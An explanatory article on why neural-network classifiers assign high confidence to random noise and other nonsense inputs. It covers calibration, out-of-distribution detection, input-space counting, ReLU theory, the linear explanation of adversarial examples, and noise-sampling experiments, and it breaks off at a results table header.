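# Why classifiers are confident about nonsense inputs sampled from their input space

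## What it means to sample a model's input space

An image classifier takes an image and returns, for each class on a fixed list, a number between 0 and 1 that its users read as a probability. Engineers build one by running labelled examples through a neural network and adjusting its parameters until the outputs match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of further examples of the same kind. But the network also accepts images unlike those examples. If it takes a 28 by 28 grid of grey values, it returns a full set of class probabilities for every such grid. Often the largest is close to 1 even though the grid shows nothing a person could name.

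Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network, with three layers of 256 units, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.69% of the test digits. They then gave it images of random noise. The probability it assigned to its top digit averaged 91% when the pixel values came from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and 83% when they came from a uniform one. For the real digits it misclassified, the average was 86%, lower than for Gaussian noise.

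### Logits, confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest $p_i$ is the softmax confidence. Only the differences between logits count here: adding the same amount to all ten leaves every probability unchanged, so a digit can win outright on weak evidence if the evidence for the other nine is weaker still. The exponential also magnifies small differences, which is where Hendrycks and Gimpel put much of the blame. Suppose nine of ten logits equal 0. If the tenth is 3, the confidence is 69%; at 5 it is 94%, and at 10 it is 99.96%. A standard digit classifier has no eleventh output for "not a digit", and its probabilities must sum to 1. The closest it can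 come to abstaining is 10% for every digit, which takes ten equal logits. (With only two classes a single logit $z$ is enough, and the probability of one class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.)

A confidence of 91% is too high or too low only in relation to how often the answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier calibrated when the two agree: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

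$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where the probability runs over one particular joint distribution of inputs and labels. In practice that is the distribution behind both the training and the test data. Even there, networks tend to claim too much. A ten-class image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had a mean confidence of 0.981 on a set where its accuracy was 92.4%. In *ADS-C* (2026) the median confidence of a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, exceeded 0.99999.

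Neither figure measures how a network behaves on static, because static has practically no weight in the distribution they average over. A network could be perfectly calibrated on digits and still assign 99.99% confidence to every image of static. No ten-class softmax classifier can be calibrated on static alone, because its confidence is always at least 10%, while its accuracy is zero since no label is right.

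The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the training examples. For MNIST, it depends on how the digits were written, scanned and cropped. Inputs from this distribution are in-distribution, and inputs from any other are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The term describes where an input came from, not whether it is meaningful. Printed characters and static are both OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network had an average confidence of 92% on one set of printed characters. A nonsense input is one that people would not assign to any of the model's classes. Strictly, this makes a photograph of a horse nonsense to a digit classifier, but random draws produce horses so rarely that this doesn't matter.

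Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means using a score, often the softmax confidence, to decide whether an input came from the training distribution. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. Confidence can rank inputs well even when it is absurd as a probability. In the MNIST experiment, mean confidence on uniform static was 83%, but the AUROC was 99% because real digits nearly always scored even higher.

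Nonsense inputs differ from adversarial examples, which are real inputs with small, deliberately chosen alterations. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel of the MNIST test digits by 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased a classifier's error. A simple softmax classifier then misclassified 99.9% of them, with an average confidence of 79.3%. People can still read the altered digits, so each has a correct label, whereas static has none. There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of input, because a large enough shift in the same direction turns a digit into a nonsense input, which Goodfellow and colleagues call a "rubbish class" example.

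### The size of the space

The input space is the set of all inputs that a model can accept. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, write it as $\{0, \dots, N\}^D$. Each input has $D$ positions that each hold one of $N+1$ values, so there are $(N+1)^D$ possible inputs. The positions are pixels in an image and tokens (words or pieces of words) in text.

| Input space | Positions | Values per position | Number of inputs |
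|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 binary images | 25 | 2 | $3.4 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 9 by 9 binary images | 81 | 2 | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 25 tokens of text for GPT-2, an early language model | 25 | 50,257 | $3 \times 10^{117}$ |
| 28 by 28 images, 256 grey levels | 784 | 256 | $10^{1888}$ |
| 32 by 32 colour images | 3,072 | 256 | $10^{7398}$ |

Liu and colleagues ran a network on every one of the 5 by 5 images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) shrank MNIST to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, about the smallest format in which the digits stay readable. Going through every possible image in that format would take about 77 million years at a billion images a second. The 70,000 images in the original MNIST collection are about one in $10^{1883}$ of the images that their format allows.

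That last ratio understates the share of legible digits, since there are far more of them than anyone has collected. People can still read an MNIST image if each pixel strays from its original value by up to a quarter of the brightness range. Every pixel then has at least 64 permissible levels, so a single image has at least $64^{784}$, or about $10^{1416}$, legible versions. That many versions fill one part in $10^{472}$ of the space. Counting the same minimum number for each of the 70,000 MNIST images raises the share to at most one part in $10^{467}$. Meaningful images are therefore practically inexhaustible, but still so sparse that a random draw will effectively never produce one. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks built from linear parts behave reasonably only on "a very thin manifold encompassing the training data". The count supports the claim that the manifold is thin,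 but how a network behaves off it has to be tested by experiment.

### Three ways to draw an input

Ordinary testing draws inputs from the training distribution, so it measures how the model performs on the kind of data its builders had in mind. Liu and colleagues say the result rests on a very small and potentially biased subset of the input space.

Uniform sampling makes every point of the input space equally likely. For a 784-pixel image, this means choosing each pixel's value independently, with the same chance for all 256 levels, so every complete image has probability $1/256^{784}$. Almost every image sampled this way is static. (Gaussian static is not uniform, because it favours some values over others and can even fall outside the permitted range.) In *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue for equal weights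 on the grounds that someone with no prior knowledge of the inputs has no reason to treat one as more important than another, a principle they take from statistical physics. It is a convention for counting inputs and does not predict which ones a working system will receive.

Sampling at in-distribution outputs still weights inputs equally, but it draws only from inputs whose outputs fall in the range the model produces on real data. One can draw uniformly from the whole space and discard inputs whose outputs fall outside that range, but the remaining inputs can be so rare that nearly every draw is discarded. Liu and colleagues therefore adapted an algorithm from physics that steers towards rarely visited outputs while estimating the output distribution, which is the number of inputs that produce each output value. They applied it to a network that told handwritten zeros from ones with 97.8%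 test accuracy. They sampled hundreds of images this way and could not recognise a digit in any of them.

If a few of the real digits are ambiguous, the range of outputs includes the point where the classifier is undecided, so an input whose output falls in that range may not be classified confidently. Splitting the range into narrow bins avoids this problem.

This result comes mostly from giving every pixel pattern equal weight. *BAYES-TREX*, by Booth, Zhou and colleagues, also selects inputs by the model's output, because a test set may hold few examples of a behaviour such as a confident failure. But it draws them from a given data distribution, so its samples are in-distribution by design. With equal weights, selecting for the same outputs also admits inputs that the data distribution would exclude.

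### How a near-perfect test score leaves room for nonsense

Let $N_{\text{meaningful}}$ be the number of recognisable inputs whose outputs fall in the chosen range, and $N_{\text{nonsense}}$ the number of nonsense inputs whose outputs fall there too. A uniform draw from that range returns something recognisable with probability

$$\frac{N_{\text{meaningful}}}{N_{\text{meaningful}} + N_{\text{nonsense}}}.$$

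An invented example shows what a test set can and cannot reveal about this fraction. A space contains 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are recognisable digits, and real digits typically receive a confidence of 90% or more. Three models each label 990 of the 1,000 digits correctly with at least that confidence. They differ only in how they treat the other 999,000 inputs.

| Invented model | Digits in range | Nonsense in range | Recognisable share of a draw |
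|---|---|---|---|
| A | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| B | 990 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| C | 990 | 999,000 | 0.1% |

On a test set of 200 digits, each model gives about 198 confident correct answers. The test set contains no nonsense inputs, so we can't use it to estimate $N_{\text{nonsense}}$ or tell the models apart, however large we make it.

Model B is highly confident about only 2% of nonsense inputs, yet 95% of the inputs it is confident about are nonsense. Similarly, even an accurate screening test for a rare disease yields mostly false alarms. For half of B's confident inputs to be digits, B could be confident about only 990 of the 999,000 nonsense inputs, or about one in a thousand. The limit is far stricter in the real MNIST format. If legible digits made up one part in $10^{467}$ of the space, a model could be confident about only around one in $10^{467}$ nonsense inputs to reach the same half.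 Nobody knows the true number of legible digits, but no plausible estimate would make this limit easy to meet.

Ordinary training does not push a model to meet this requirement. A classifier learns the probability of each class given an input from the training distribution. It does not learn how probable the input itself is, and Liu and colleagues argue that a model facing arbitrary inputs would need to learn that as well. None of this proves that a particular network resembles B or C. A network could give low confidence to nearly everything outside its training data, as A does, without contradicting the counting argument, which shows only that the test score is not evidence either way.

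To measure the fraction on a real model, the *Internet Scale* study splits the outputs into bins and combines two quantities: $\rho(z)$, the number of inputs in the whole space whose output falls in bin $z$, and $r(z)$, the share of a bin's inputs that people find recognisable. The recognisable share over a set of bins is then

$$\frac{\sum_z r(z)\,\rho(z)}{\sum_z \rho(z)}.$$

The weights matter a great deal. Suppose that 400 of B's confident inputs score above 99%, and that 320 of these are digits ($r = 0.8$). The other 20,570 score between 90% and 99% and include 670 digits ($r \approx 0.03$). Inspecting thirty samples from each bin and averaging the two results would give 42%, when the true share is 4.7%. In a space of realistic size, the bins can differ by many orders of magnitude, and then the largest bin almost entirely determines the result. The score $r$ also depends on human judgement.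 When two people rated the same samples in a small check by Liu and colleagues, bins with averages between 0.19 and 0.26 showed a spread of up to 0.05, which is small compared with the differences in $\rho$.

### Existence, share and frequency

The statement "the model is confident about nonsense" can mean that some nonsense inputs get confident predictions, that such inputs fill much of the input space, or that they will often occur in use. These claims need different evidence, but people regularly use evidence for one to support another.

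A single example or a proof is enough to show that a classifier is confident about some nonsense inputs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found examples by simulated evolution. They started from random images, altered them at random and kept the alterations that raised a network's confidence. In fewer than 50 rounds, this produced images that looked nothing like digits but that an MNIST network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. They called these "fooling images". This kind of search can find high-confidence images even if they are rare, so its success doesn't show how common they are.

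Measuring the share of confident nonsense requires uniform draws or an estimate of the output distribution. It also requires saying which share is meant, since confident nonsense fills only 2% of model B's space but makes up 95% of the inputs about which B is confident. Random draws measure the 2% well but are poor at ruling anything out. Pearce and colleagues drew $2^{27}$ inputs, about 134 million, from the 9 by 9 space. Even if none of them had been confident nonsense, the usual 95% statistical bound (three divided by the number of draws) would still have allowed about $5 \times 10^{16}$ such images. The draws with the highest confidence were noisy, but all of them contained features reminiscent of digits, which is more favorable to the network than the result on zeros and ones. The two experiments used different networks, image formats and sampling methods, and Liu and colleagues warn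 that their findings are specific to the models they sampled.

How often a deployed model confidently classifies nonsense depends on where its inputs come from, and uniform sampling gives no information about that. A digit reader behind a scanner will receive smudges, empty boxes and stray letters, but static only if the hardware fails. A model open to the public receives whatever people choose to type or upload. An attacker who can search for nonsense inputs that the model classifies confidently needs only one, so whether such inputs exist matters more than what share of the input space they occupy. The relevant evidence about frequency comes from tests on realistic unfamiliar data and records from systems in service. Pearce and colleagues point out that the usual out-of-distribution benchmarks, which borrow images from an unrelated dataset, cover a tiny fraction of the input space. The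 benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about the share of the space that gets confident predictions, but they can still be used to estimate frequency if the borrowed images resemble what the model will be given.

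## Mathematical arguments for confidence away from the training data

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. For $N$ training examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i),$$

where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. An example costs 0.01 if that probability is 99% and 4.6 if it is 1%. The sum runs over the training examples and nothing else. Two networks that agree on every training digit therefore have the same loss, even if one returns 10% for each digit when shown static and the other returns 99.9% for the digit 5. Training does nothing to favour the first.

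Softmax divides the whole 100% among the known classes. This makes sense under what *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) calls the closed-set assumption, that the inputs a model receives later come from the same distribution as its training data. The result is the probability of each class given that the input belongs to one of them, and this can be extreme even for an input that none of them would produce. Suppose measurements from class A follow a bell curve around −1 and those from class B a bell curve around +1, both with standard deviation 1, and the two classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A at a measurement $x$ are $e^{2x}$. At $x = 10$ the confidence in B is 99.9999998%, although B produces a value that high only about once in $10^{19}$ measurements. The arithmetic is correct,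 because if the measurement came from A or B, it almost certainly came from B.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate uncertainty about an input's label from uncertainty about whether the input came from the training distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane if the aeroplane has features that distinguish cats from dogs. The researchers also trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect photographs of dogs by how far the network's internal features lay from those of the training images. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. A network that only has to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks can do so without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

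Training can also raise confidence on all inputs as a side effect. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, doubling every logit lowers the loss further because it widens the correct class's lead and so raises its probability. Doubling the last layer's parameters doubles the logits for every input, including static. In a two-class network, static with a logit lead of 1 gets 73% confidence, which rises to 88% after one doubling and 98% after another. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that engineers often add to the loss, works against this.

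*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) describes an ordinary classifier's output on out-of-distribution data as arbitrary. That is a fair summary of what the loss alone implies, but arbitrary outputs need not be confident. Explaining why so many networks are confident requires looking at how they compute their logits.

### Why noise images get similar answers

The simplest classifier has two classes and one logit, a weighted sum of the pixel values: $z = w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]^D$, so that each of the $D$ values is independent of the others, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. Then

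$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(z) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i^2 .$$

A 32 by 32 colour image has $D = 3{,}072$ values. For illustration, suppose the classifier's weights average 0.002, with a root-mean-square size of 0.02. The mean logit is then $3{,}072 \times 0.002 / 2 \approx 3.07$. The variance is $3{,}072 \times 0.0004 / 12 \approx 0.102$, so the standard deviation is 0.32. The logit is a sum of thousands of small independent terms, so it closely follows a bell curve, and about 95% of noise images have a logit between 2.43 and 3.71. The classifier assigns all of these to the same class with between 92% and 98% confidence. It would choose the other class only if the logit fell 9.6 standard deviations below its mean, which for practical purposes never happens.

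Changing the average weight while keeping the root-mean-square size at 0.02 moves the whole group of noise images together:

| Average weight | Logit (mean ± standard deviation) | Confidence of about 95% of noise images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ± 0.32 | 50% to 65% |
| 0.001 | 1.54 ± 0.32 | 71% to 90% |
| 0.002 | 3.07 ± 0.32 | 92% to 98% |
| 0.004 | 6.14 ± 0.32 | 99.6% to 99.9% |

The classifier gives similar outputs for different noise images because the input has many dimensions. As pixels are added, the mean logit grows in proportion to $D$, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$. With the same kind of weights on a 5 by 5 image, nearly one noise image in five would fall on the other side of the boundary. The confidence comes from the weights' bias towards one class, not from high dimension. In the first row of the table, the outputs are just as similar across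 images, but they are all roughly 50%.

An average weight of 0.002 is small compared with the weights themselves, but too large to be chance. The average of 3,072 weights of this size drawn at random around zero would typically differ from zero by 0.00036. An average more than five times that would have to come from training, for instance because photographs of one class are brighter than those of the other.

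The mean logit is also exactly the logit of a plain grey image in which every value is 0.5, so a linear classifier gives static nearly the same answer as the grey image. In pixel space, a random colour image lies about 16 units from the grey image ($\sqrt{3{,}072/12}$). But a linear classifier's logit depends on the image's position along only one direction, and along any one direction fixed in advance the random image is typically only 0.29 units away.

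The linear calculation also depends on the kind of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues used Gaussian noise centred on zero. If its standard deviation is 1, the sum of the weights no longer affects the logit's mean, and the logit's spread is about 3.5 times as large. The calculation then predicts that the chosen class will vary more from image to image, though one of their networks still put nearly half of its false positives in a single class, the digit 5.

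All of this is an illustration for a linear model, and real image classifiers are not linear. Part of it carries over anyway. For any logit $z(x)$ that changes continuously with the pixels, however crooked its graph, a standard result called the Poincaré inequality gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(z) \le \frac{1}{\pi^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla z(x) \rVert^2$$

for uniform noise, where the gradient $\nabla z$ lists how fast the logit changes with each pixel. In the linear example the gradient is $w$ everywhere, and the inequality limits the standard deviation to 0.35, close to the exact 0.32. The number of pixels does not appear in it. A deep network therefore gives nearly all noise images similar logits if its gradients on noise are short enough. Whether they are short is a matter for measurement, and the inequality leaves open which logits the images share.

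Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proves a related bound for two-class networks of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Start from an input $x$ and add a displacement of length $r$ in a random direction. If the network has $n$ units, and $x$ lies at distance $a$ from the nearest point at which any unit switches on or off, the predicted class stays the same with probability at least

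$$1 - n\,e^{-a^2 d / 2r^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of input values. For small disturbances of a fixed length this improves very quickly with dimension. Static is a different case, because its distance from the grey card grows with dimension as well. Setting $r^2 = d/12$ turns the exponent into $-6a^2$, and $d$ cancels. For a network with 10,000 units, the bound would then guarantee 99% agreement only if the grey card lay more than 1.5 units from every switching point, which is a lot to ask when each unit can supply one. The bound is much better evidence about slightly noisy photographs than about static. It also concerns the predicted class and not the confidence, and Kůrková notes that the proof does not extend to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

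Evidence suggests that the shared answer is often unsure. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, compared networks' outputs with the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class among the training labels, so 10% each if ten classes are equally common. They tested image and text models on data that differed from the training data, such as corrupted photographs, sketches and artistic renditions. The easier it was to distinguish the new data from the training data, the closer the outputs came to the class frequencies.

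Kang and colleagues' explanation is that each layer responds mainly to a limited set of directions, and the features of training images lie largely along them. The features of unfamiliar images fit these directions less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, leaving the effect of the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they computed the output from these constants alone, it was close to the class frequencies. In the linear example, this would correspond to the first row of the table. However, the explanation doesn't cover all nonsense inputs. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and say they cannot yet characterise when the pattern will hold. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network, which averaged 91% confidence on Gaussian noise, did not revert to 10% per digit.

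### ReLU networks far from the origin

High confidence can be proved in one setting, networks built from ReLU units, and the proof depends on how those units divide the input space. As long as no unit switches on or off, every layer only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds constants, so each logit is an affine function of the pixels (a weighted sum plus a constant). A different pattern of active units gives a different affine function, and each pattern holds on a region with flat faces. A network with finitely many units has finitely many patterns, so finitely many regions cover the entire space, and some of them must extend to infinity.

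In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) show how training data changes these regions in a simple case. They fitted the curve $x^2$ with a network that had one layer of 12 ReLU units, each of which can put one bend in the graph. As the training set grew from 5 to 150 points, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places. Beyond the last bend on each side, the graph continues in a straight line forever, whatever the true curve does.

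Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this means for softmax confidence. On region $l$, write the logits as $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where the matrix $V^l$ has one row for each class. Assume that no $V^l$ contains two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ and every $\epsilon > 0$ there are a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

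$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

and the confidence in $k$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows without limit. "Almost every" leaves out a set of inputs with zero volume.

The proof follows the ray from the origin through $x$. Every region is convex: a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. Once the ray has left a region, it can therefore never return, and since there are only finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ along the ray is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of the matrix and $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ is its weighted sum for $x$. This is a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $\langle v_k, x \rangle$. Because the rows all differ, two classes can tie for the steepest slope only on a set of directions with zero volume.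 Otherwise a single class $k^*$ has the steepest slope, and its confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha \langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x \rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}.$$

Every exponent in the sum heads for minus infinity, so the sum vanishes and the confidence tends to 1.

An invented network with one input, one ReLU unit and two classes is enough to see both the theorem and its condition at work. Let the logit of the first class exceed that of the second by $3\max(0, x) - 2$. For positive $x$ the gap is $3x - 2$:

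| $x$ | Logit gap | Confidence in the first class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 28 | $1 - 7 \times 10^{-13}$ |

For negative $x$ the unit is off and the gap stays at −2, so the confidence in the second class remains at 88% however far one goes in that direction. The theorem's condition fails there because the two logits have identical rows, so neither changes faster than the other. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway, and they know of no way to enforce them during training. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because the argument still holds when two classes have identical rows if a third class has a steeper slope.

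The theorem makes no assumptions about training data, so it holds for a network with random parameters as well as for a trained one. In the paper's title, "far away from the training data" amounts to "far from the origin". The missing training signal helps to explain why ordinary training doesn't steer networks towards the exceptional case, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant. Confidence still approaches 1, but farther from the origin. Dividing the gap in the example by 10 lowers the confidence at $x = 10$ to 94%, but at $x = 100$ the divided gap is 29.8 and the confidence is again practically 1.

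Softmax is not to blame by itself. Hein and colleagues prove the opposite result for radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}.$$

Far from every training example, all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of nearly $1/K$. The distance needed for this grows very slowly with the size of the coefficients. For example, suppose there are ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, and the coefficients of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total. Then at a distance of 2.7 from the nearest training example, every probability is between 9% and 11%.

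This makes RBF networks less accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an RBF unit responds only near a specific point, so significant changes to an image disrupt its response, whereas a linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction and generalises better. They also tried deeper networks with RBF-like units, but every version that damped its responses enough to resist adversarial examples had a high error even on its training set.

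The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units (the leaky version lets a small part of a negative sum through), along with max and average pooling. Many current networks use smooth alternatives to ReLU, and Rocha and colleagues warn that the theorem does not automatically extend to these. When they measured a network of GELU units, the network's output grew in both directions, even though a GELU unit approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, which might suggest that the output would level off in one direction. Layer normalisation, which is standard in language models, can prevent the growth altogether. It divides a layer's activations by their spread, so multiplying them all by 1,000 leaves the result practically unchanged.

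### The limit set by pixel values

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. The theorem shows that confidence is high at some sufficiently large distance, but it does not guarantee that any valid image is that far away. On average, 12 of the 3,072 values in a random colour image are already at the top of the 256 levels, so multiplying the image by any $\alpha$ above 1 almost always takes it out of the input space.

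To measure how far inputs must be scaled in practice, they took 10,000 uniformly random images for each of four trained networks and found the smallest factor $\alpha \ge 1$ by which each image had to be multiplied for the confidence to reach 99.9%. They also clipped the enlarged images to the permitted range, which sets every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence. The last column of the table follows from the median factor alone, because multiplying uniform values by $\alpha$ puts a share $1 - 1/\alpha$ of them at or above 1.

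| Training data | Median $\alpha$ for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% confidence after cutting back | Values at maximum after cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% | about 33% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% | about 96% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, ten classes) | 8.1 | 99.9% | about 88% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 9.9 | 99.8% | about 90% |

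The images in the third column are valid but meaningless, so confident nonsense exists within the permitted range for these networks. The experiment doesn't estimate how much of that range it occupies. In three of the four cases the images are mostly saturated, with only scattered darker values, and uniform sampling would practically never produce one like them. The table is mildly reassuring about unscaled uniform noise. All four medians are above 1, so at least half of the images had not reached 99.9% confidence before Hein and colleagues scaled them up, though they may still have been at 90%.

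*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives reason to doubt that the theorem's final affine piece begins inside the permitted range. The paper presents a method for finding every point at which a ReLU network's behaviour changes along a straight line between two inputs. Between two such points, each unit's input changes linearly, so the method can calculate where it crosses zero. It does this for the first layer, splits the line at the crossings, and repeats the calculation for the next layer on each piece. On lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images, it found averages of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 affine pieces for three networks. If black corresponds to the origin, these lines are the first parts of the theorem's rays. The theorem requires only that each ray has a last piece, however far out it begins, and these networks have thousands of pieces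 within the range of ordinary images.

The argument does work at short range for a ReLU network that adds no constants in any layer. In such a network, multiplying an image by any $\alpha > 0$ multiplies every logit by $\alpha$. Dim static with values between 0 and 0.5 can double in brightness without leaving the allowed range, and the top logit's lead over each of the others then doubles too. Most networks do add constants, so brightening an image can raise or lower their confidence until the ray reaches its final region.

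### The linear explanation and its test

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that does not require leaving the range. They devised it for adversarial examples and then extended it to nonsense inputs. If a classifier adds up contributions from many pixels, small changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the logit. Shift each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With $n$ pixels and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the logit rises by

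$$w \cdot \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) = \epsilon\, m\, n .$$

The largest change to any pixel stays at $\epsilon$, while the effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

The invented linear classifier from earlier, whose weights average zero, gave nearly all noise about 50% confidence. If its weights follow a bell curve, their average magnitude is about 0.016. Shifting every value by 0.1 in the chosen direction raises the logit by $0.1 \times 0.016 \times 3{,}072 \approx 4.9$, or about 4.7 after allowing for values already near the limit. This raises the confidence to 99%, but the picture still looks like static. Shifts of the same size with random signs would change the logit by only about 0.11. So a classifier can give low confidence to almost every random draw and still give high confidence to nonsense inputs close to each one.

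Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compare random and adversarial disturbances of real images. They prove that if an input lies near a flat decision boundary, the chance that a random disturbance pushes it across is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. In their experiments with two-class networks on CIFAR-10, a gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. For each image on which it succeeded, they tried 2,000 random disturbances of up to five times the length of the successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 changed the network's answer for only 2.6% of these images.

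At ten times the length, the share of images for which at least one random disturbance succeeded rose to 41%, far more than flat boundaries would allow. In 3,072 dimensions, a random disturbance ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary typically covers less than a fifth of that distance towards the boundary, and 2,000 attempts would succeed for about three images in 100,000. Either the boundaries curve towards the images or the attack had overestimated how far away they were. In both cases, assuming flat boundaries gives the right direction for the effect but a badly wrong estimate of its size.

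Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the argument to hold, because engineers design units such as ReLU to behave almost linearly so that networks are easier to train. They tracked one network's logits as they moved a handwritten 4 further and further along the direction computed from the gradient. The logits changed in conspicuously straight segments, and the predictions were very extreme by the time the image had turned into nonsense.

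"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes. The paper tested a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network on adversarial digits generated with a deep network. On digits that both the deep network and the model being compared got wrong, the linear classifier chose the deep network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time, while the RBF network did so only 54.3% of the time. This is what one would expect if the deep network resembled a linear classifier trained on the same data. The paper also concludes from linearity that one can find confident predictions on nonsense inputs by moving far enough from the data.

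Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the assumption of linearity directly. If a network were linear around an image, the straight line from the image to its adversarial version would lie within one affine piece, but they found many pieces on such lines. In one set of tests with normally trained networks, the adversarial lines had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as lines from the same images in random directions (interquartile range 0.99 to 1.76). The networks were, if anything, less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones.

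Having many pieces would barely weaken the explanation if their slopes were nearly the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients on the pieces along the line. The average difference was more than 250%, so the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the network's behaviour even a short distance away. They also found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input. This makes them more linear than ordinary networks, which is evidence against the diagnosis that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear".

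This result is strong evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples in its original form. A step along the gradient still works as an attack, but this cannot be because the logits follow a single slope from the image to its altered copy. The test is weaker evidence against the linear explanation of nonsense inputs, because all its lines start at real test images and cover short distances. It doesn't measure how networks behave around static or along the long path from a digit to a nonsense input. It also doesn't contradict the theorem about ReLU networks, since that proof works with any finite number of linear pieces.

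The test rules out treating a deep network's gradient at a photograph as the weights of a linear classifier and using them to calculate how the network will respond to noise. The Poincaré inequality does not assume the network is linear, so it still limits how much the logits can vary over noise, but it requires the gradients at the noise images themselves. Finding the logits on which those images agree, and hence the confidence, requires running the network on them.

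## Experiments with randomly drawn inputs

The simplest experiment is to generate noise, run a trained network on it and record the probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, in an appendix to their paper on adversarial examples. They generated 10,000 images of 784 values, drawing each value independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ran them through several classifiers trained on MNIST. They also ran 1,000 colour images of the same noise through a network trained on CIFAR-10. Noise has no correct label, so they counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5.

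| Network | Training data | Noise images counted as errors | Average confidence on errors |
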